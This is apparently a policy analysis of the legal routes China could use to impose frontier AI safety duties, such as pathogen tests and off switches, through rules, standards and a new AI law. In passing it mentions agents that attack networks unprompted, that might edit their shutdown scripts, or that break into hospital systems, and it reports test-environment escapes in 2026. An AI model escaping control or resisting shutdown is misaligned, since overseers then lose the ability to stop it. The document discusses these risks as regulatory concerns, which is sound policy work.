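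The measures cite the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, which give the rules on children a fairly firm basis. The basis for protecting adults from emotional dependence is weaker, since the measures otherwise cite only the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. So the CAC seems willing to base specific duties on quite general legal grounds.

A rule on pathogen tests would be harder to base on existing law than a rule on companion services. Companion services handle users' personal data and deal with the public every day, but a laboratory that trains a model and posts the weights may do neither. The CAC might then have to rely on Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which is a weak basis for a new duty.

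The penalties are the bigger problem. The December draft of the companion measures set no fine. Under the draft, as under the 2023 Interim Measures, officials would first apply the penalties in higher laws. If there were none, they would warn, criticise, order a correction and, if necessary, suspend the service. A company that mishandles a child's personal data can therefore face a very large fine under the Personal Information Protection Law. But if a company ignored an adult in danger or a developer skipped a pathogen test, and no higher law covered the failure, a departmental rule could set only a small fine.

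#### Using the filing system

The CAC might be able to create the duty without a new rule. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessments they already submit for the algorithm registry. Officials could do this in weeks. A company needs its filing accepted before it can launch a chatbot, so it would have a strong reason to test for the risk.

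This would be a good first step, but it would not cover open-weight releases or internal use. Rejecting filings because they lack a test that no published text requires would also come close to creating a licence.

### A mandatory national standard

Labelling is the best example of a general AI duty that became a detailed and binding one. It took a little under three years:

- January 2023: the deep synthesis rules take effect and require providers to label synthetic media that could mislead the public.
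- August 2023: the Interim Measures extend this to generative AI services, and TC260 publishes a non-binding guide to labelling methods.
- September 2024: the authorities publish drafts of dedicated labelling measures and of a mandatory standard.
- September 2025: the final measures and the standard, GB 45438-2025, take effect on the same day.

The measures require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The standard sets specific requirements that an inspector can measure. For example, the height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, and a label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

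In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), a report in the procuratorate's newspaper 检察日报, Zheng Fei of the China University of Political Science and Law praises the labelling system for turning an abstract legal fault into digital marks that people can verify and trace. The newspaper also cites a university team in western China, which reported that users' readiness to question content of unknown origin had risen by nearly 40% and that, in one case of fake news from abroad, hidden labels had cut tracing time from an average of 72 hours to 12. One case is weak evidence, and many AI-made videos still circulate without labels. But regulators can see who is breaking the rule, and they have acted against several companies.

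The labelling measures have more effect than their legal form suggests. The four agencies attached them to a notice, as the industry ministry and its partners later did with the measures on ethics review. The labelling measures also create no penalties and refer officials to existing laws and rules. These weaknesses matter little because the deep synthesis rules already contained the basic duty and the standard is itself binding.

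#### What a standard could add

The Standardization Law allows mandatory standards for technical requirements that protect health, safety or national security. Nobody may sell or provide a product or service that does not meet such a standard. A mandatory standard can therefore impose a requirement without a basis in the Cybersecurity Law or the Data Security Law, which is difficult to do through a departmental rule.

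But the requirement has to be technical. A method for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens would qualify, and so would rules for encrypting weights or for a working off switch. A duty to tell the CAC about a near miss is administrative, so it would need a different legal text. The ban on substandard services may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Penalties again depend on other laws. The Standardization Law refers officials to statutes such as the Product Quality Law, which sets fines of up to three times the value of the goods for products that fail safety standards. That formula works for physical goods, but a chatbot is a service, and free model weights have no price from which to calculate a fine. The Cybersecurity Law doesn't supply the missing penalty, because its penalty article for network products omits breaches of mandatory standards.

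#### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Neither the 2026 framework nor the guidelines on AI agents binds companies by itself, and it is an open question whether some of their content could become binding in the same way that labelling did.

The framework aims to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 wants a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for this purpose, and singles out agents that behave in uncontrolled ways. It also calls for work on common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. One danger it describes is an agent that forms the intention on its own to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy.

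The framework's system for grading risks would be useful to anyone drafting a binding rule. It grades them by where people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. A threshold based on intelligence could separate frontier models from ordinary ones. The other two criteria would work badly for a model that only its developer uses, since it has few users and may have no particular application.

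Earlier versions of the framework suggest that this kind of content becomes binding slowly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules. The 2025 version included kill switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a model, but more than a year later, no mandatory standard requires a kill switch for general-purpose models. By comparison, the labelling standard took about a year from its first draft to its entry into force.

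Officials explaining the new framework also focus mainly on other risks. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that regular professional testing was still missing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Testing guardrails would cover some misuse, since good guardrails stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But it wouldn't show what a model can do once its guardrails are removed, which matters most for open-weight models.

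Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This system would suit assessments of dangerous capabilities well, because a developer should not be the only judge of whether its own model is safe to release.

#### The guidelines on agents

Under the May 2026 guidelines, developers should detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines are narrower than the framework and easier to turn into a test.

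TC260 has started on the standards. Its report on agent security proposed eight, and AI Safety in China reports that the committee is giving priority to six of them over the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting agents to each other and classifying applications by their security. A general framework standard is first on the list and will probably appear first. Most of TC260's AI standards have been recommended rather than mandatory, so these may well be too. In that case, a rule or a law would still have to make them binding.

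A requirement that AI agents stop on command seems the most realistic candidate for a mandatory standard. Inspectors could run an agent on a hundred tasks, give the stop command at random moments and count how often it halts within a few seconds. They could also check whether the agent can edit the shutdown script. People can agree that an off switch should work without agreeing on how likely a loss of control is.

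Pathogen tests are harder to standardise. A mandatory standard is a public document, and publishing good test questions about weapons would help people who want to build them and let developers train their models to pass. TC260 could avoid this by publishing the categories and the method but not the questions. The existing standard for generative AI similarly has each provider build its own question bank. TC260 would also have to decide how much help a model can give before it fails, and experts on biological weapons disagree about that.

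Political priority may matter more than any of these technical problems. Labels help officials control content, which they have long cared about. In late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI could escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 have probably changed some minds since then.

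### A new law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the high-technology department at the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency), said the government would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reports that Wang also promised faster work on laws about data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. The government therefore intends to write a general AI law and keep adding specialised ones.

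The planning agency can't pass a law, and the legislature has been more cautious. The State Council's 2026 plan refers to accelerating comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI. Under the Standing Committee's plan, published the same day in May, the responsible bodies are to research and draft such legislation, and its review will depend on circumstances. Neither passage, as quoted in Legal Daily, contains a date.

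A bill can pass fairly quickly once it reaches the Standing Committee. The Data Security Law passed about a year after its first reading. If a draft AI law reaches the committee in 2027, it could be in force in 2028, but the drafters have missed earlier targets.

#### Four drafts by scholars

Four groups of legal scholars have published drafts of their own. Geopolitechs doubts that academic debate has had much influence on policy. Still, official drafters will have these texts to consult, and the differences between the texts show the choices that lawmakers would have to make.

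| Draft | Form | Closest provisions to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (first version 2023) | Full-length model law | Licences for AI on a "negative list" |
| Zhang Linghan's group, China University of Political Science and Law (2024) | Full-length law | Extra duties for "critical AI", including large foundation models |
| Nanjing University (April 2026) | Short basic law of 13 pages | Lists of prohibited uses and high-risk activities |
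| Zhejiang University (September 2026; second version in November) | 99 articles in eight chapters | Rules on agents' authority and on liability |

The Academy's draft would give the state the most control before release. A developer would need a licence to develop or offer any AI on the negative list, while other systems would only need a filing. An agency could add models with dangerous biological knowledge to the list without going back to the legislature, a kind of power that the Cybersecurity Law's AI article does not grant.

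Zhang's group classes foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) as critical AI if they exceed a certain level of computing power, size or use. This would cover most frontier models, including those that are good at biology without being designed for it, but might miss a small specialised model trained on viral genomes. *AI Policy in China* finds several provisions relevant to frontier safety in both of these drafts.

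The Nanjing draft is mostly about uses and effects. According to AI Safety in China's summary, Article 25 prohibits using AI for terrorism or to harm national security, and Article 26 treats some activities as high-risk, including uses in infrastructure, courts, schools and hospitals. Article 26 also covers systems that may trigger systemic risk through capabilities such as mass dissemination, automated decision-making or social mobilisation. A regulator could fit an escaped agent under automated decision-making. Knowledge of pathogens isn't a listed capability, but the draft may still cover it, because activities that affect people's lives or safety also count as high-risk.

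Scholars at Zhejiang University have concentrated on what agents do for their users. In *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, 杨 (2026) asks, for example, whether a user has to pay when an agent orders the wrong meal. The second version of the proposed law also covers whether giving an agent a task authorises it to deal with others on the user's behalf, and whether a user's consent entitles it to enter another company's app. A rule on the limits of an agent's authority could help decide who is responsible when an agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to test the agent first.

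The Zhejiang group also wants to reduce companies' compliance burden. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the first version responded to complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. This aim could count against a new pre-release test, or favour one if a single thorough assessment replaced several overlapping ones. Sun Xiaoxia told 红星新闻 (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, that simply restricting AI was not the answer to its risks.

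#### Research and penalties

Any of these drafts would have to deal with the gap in the Interim Measures, which exempt developers that offer nothing to the public. The Academy's licence covers research and development on listed systems, so a laboratory working on one would need the licence even if it never offered the system to the public. The Nanjing draft gives developers duties separate from those of providers, deployers and users, which would make it easier to bind a company that only trains models. A sensible law would still exempt most research, for example projects below a threshold of computing power or measured capability.

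The Nanjing scholars would have a short basic law leave the details to lower texts such as departmental rules. Unless the basic law itself sets the fines, a developer that ignored those rules would face little more in penalties than it does now.

The fines in the Personal Information Protection Law could serve as a model. The law's fixed maximum of RMB 50 million would have been about 16% of Zhipu's 2024 revenue. Its alternative maximum, 5% of turnover, would be around RMB 50 billion for Alibaba, or 5,000 times the highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law. Even a small fraction of that would make a board more willing to accept a two-week delay for testing.

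### Piece by piece, or all at once

Zhang Linghan is one of the best-known supporters of the gradual approach, although her group drafted a complete AI law. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang argued in two newspaper essays in 2025 that AI requires changes throughout the legal system, such as revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to cover assisted driving. In April 2026, two articles in state media went further and called a systematic AI law "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

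Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would also begin with separate rules and combine them into one law later. Zhi told Legal Daily that because industries differ so much, a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. In the meantime, lawmakers would learn what works from court cases and local experiments.

Local laws could impose AI safety duties as well as test ideas for national rules. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state-run magazine, describes them as exploratory steps towards national rules on AI safety. The Administrative Penalty Law lets local regulations create any penalty except detention and the loss of a business licence, so the limit on fines in departmental rules doesn't apply to them. Moonshot and Z.ai are both based in Beijing, which has the legislative powers of a province. A Beijing regulation on testing could apply to Moonshot and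 Z.ai before any national law does, though the city government may be reluctant to go first if it wants to keep its AI companies.

Regulating AI by industry makes sense for cars and hospitals, but it doesn't work well for frontier models. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and may be able to help someone enhance a virus. No transport or health ministry is responsible for the model as a whole, and the theft of its weights isn't specific to any one industry. Amending laws by sector could therefore produce careful rules for every use of a model without making anyone responsible for testing the model itself.

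Supporters of a general law can point to this. The Nanjing scholars want such a law to give the more specific rules a common legal basis, although Chen Kun, their lead author, would add separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that a law should set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. That may be the most valuable thing a general law could do for frontier AI, since the CAC, the industry ministry and the police all regulate it now.

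Choosing when to legislate is harder. The procuratorate's newspaper describes a familiar dilemma in which a technology is easy to regulate early on, when its dangers are unclear, but expensive to regulate once they are clear. Waiting for a full understanding of AI would make the law too late for any dangerous model whose weights are already public, but thresholds written into the law today would soon be out of date. The obvious compromise is to put the duty and the penalty in the law and let an agency revise the list of models and tests, as ministries already do with export controls.

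Lawmakers could enact most of that compromise by adding two more articles to the Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a 99-article law. One would give the CAC and other departments power to require tests of listed models, and the other would set the fine. Such amendments can pass quickly. The bill that added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law passed less than two months after its first reading. The pathogen test might fit better in the Biosecurity Law, which already has a catalogue of risky research and substantial fines. Lawmakers would mainly have to extend that law's definition of biotechnology research to the training of general-purpose models that reach a set level of biological capability.
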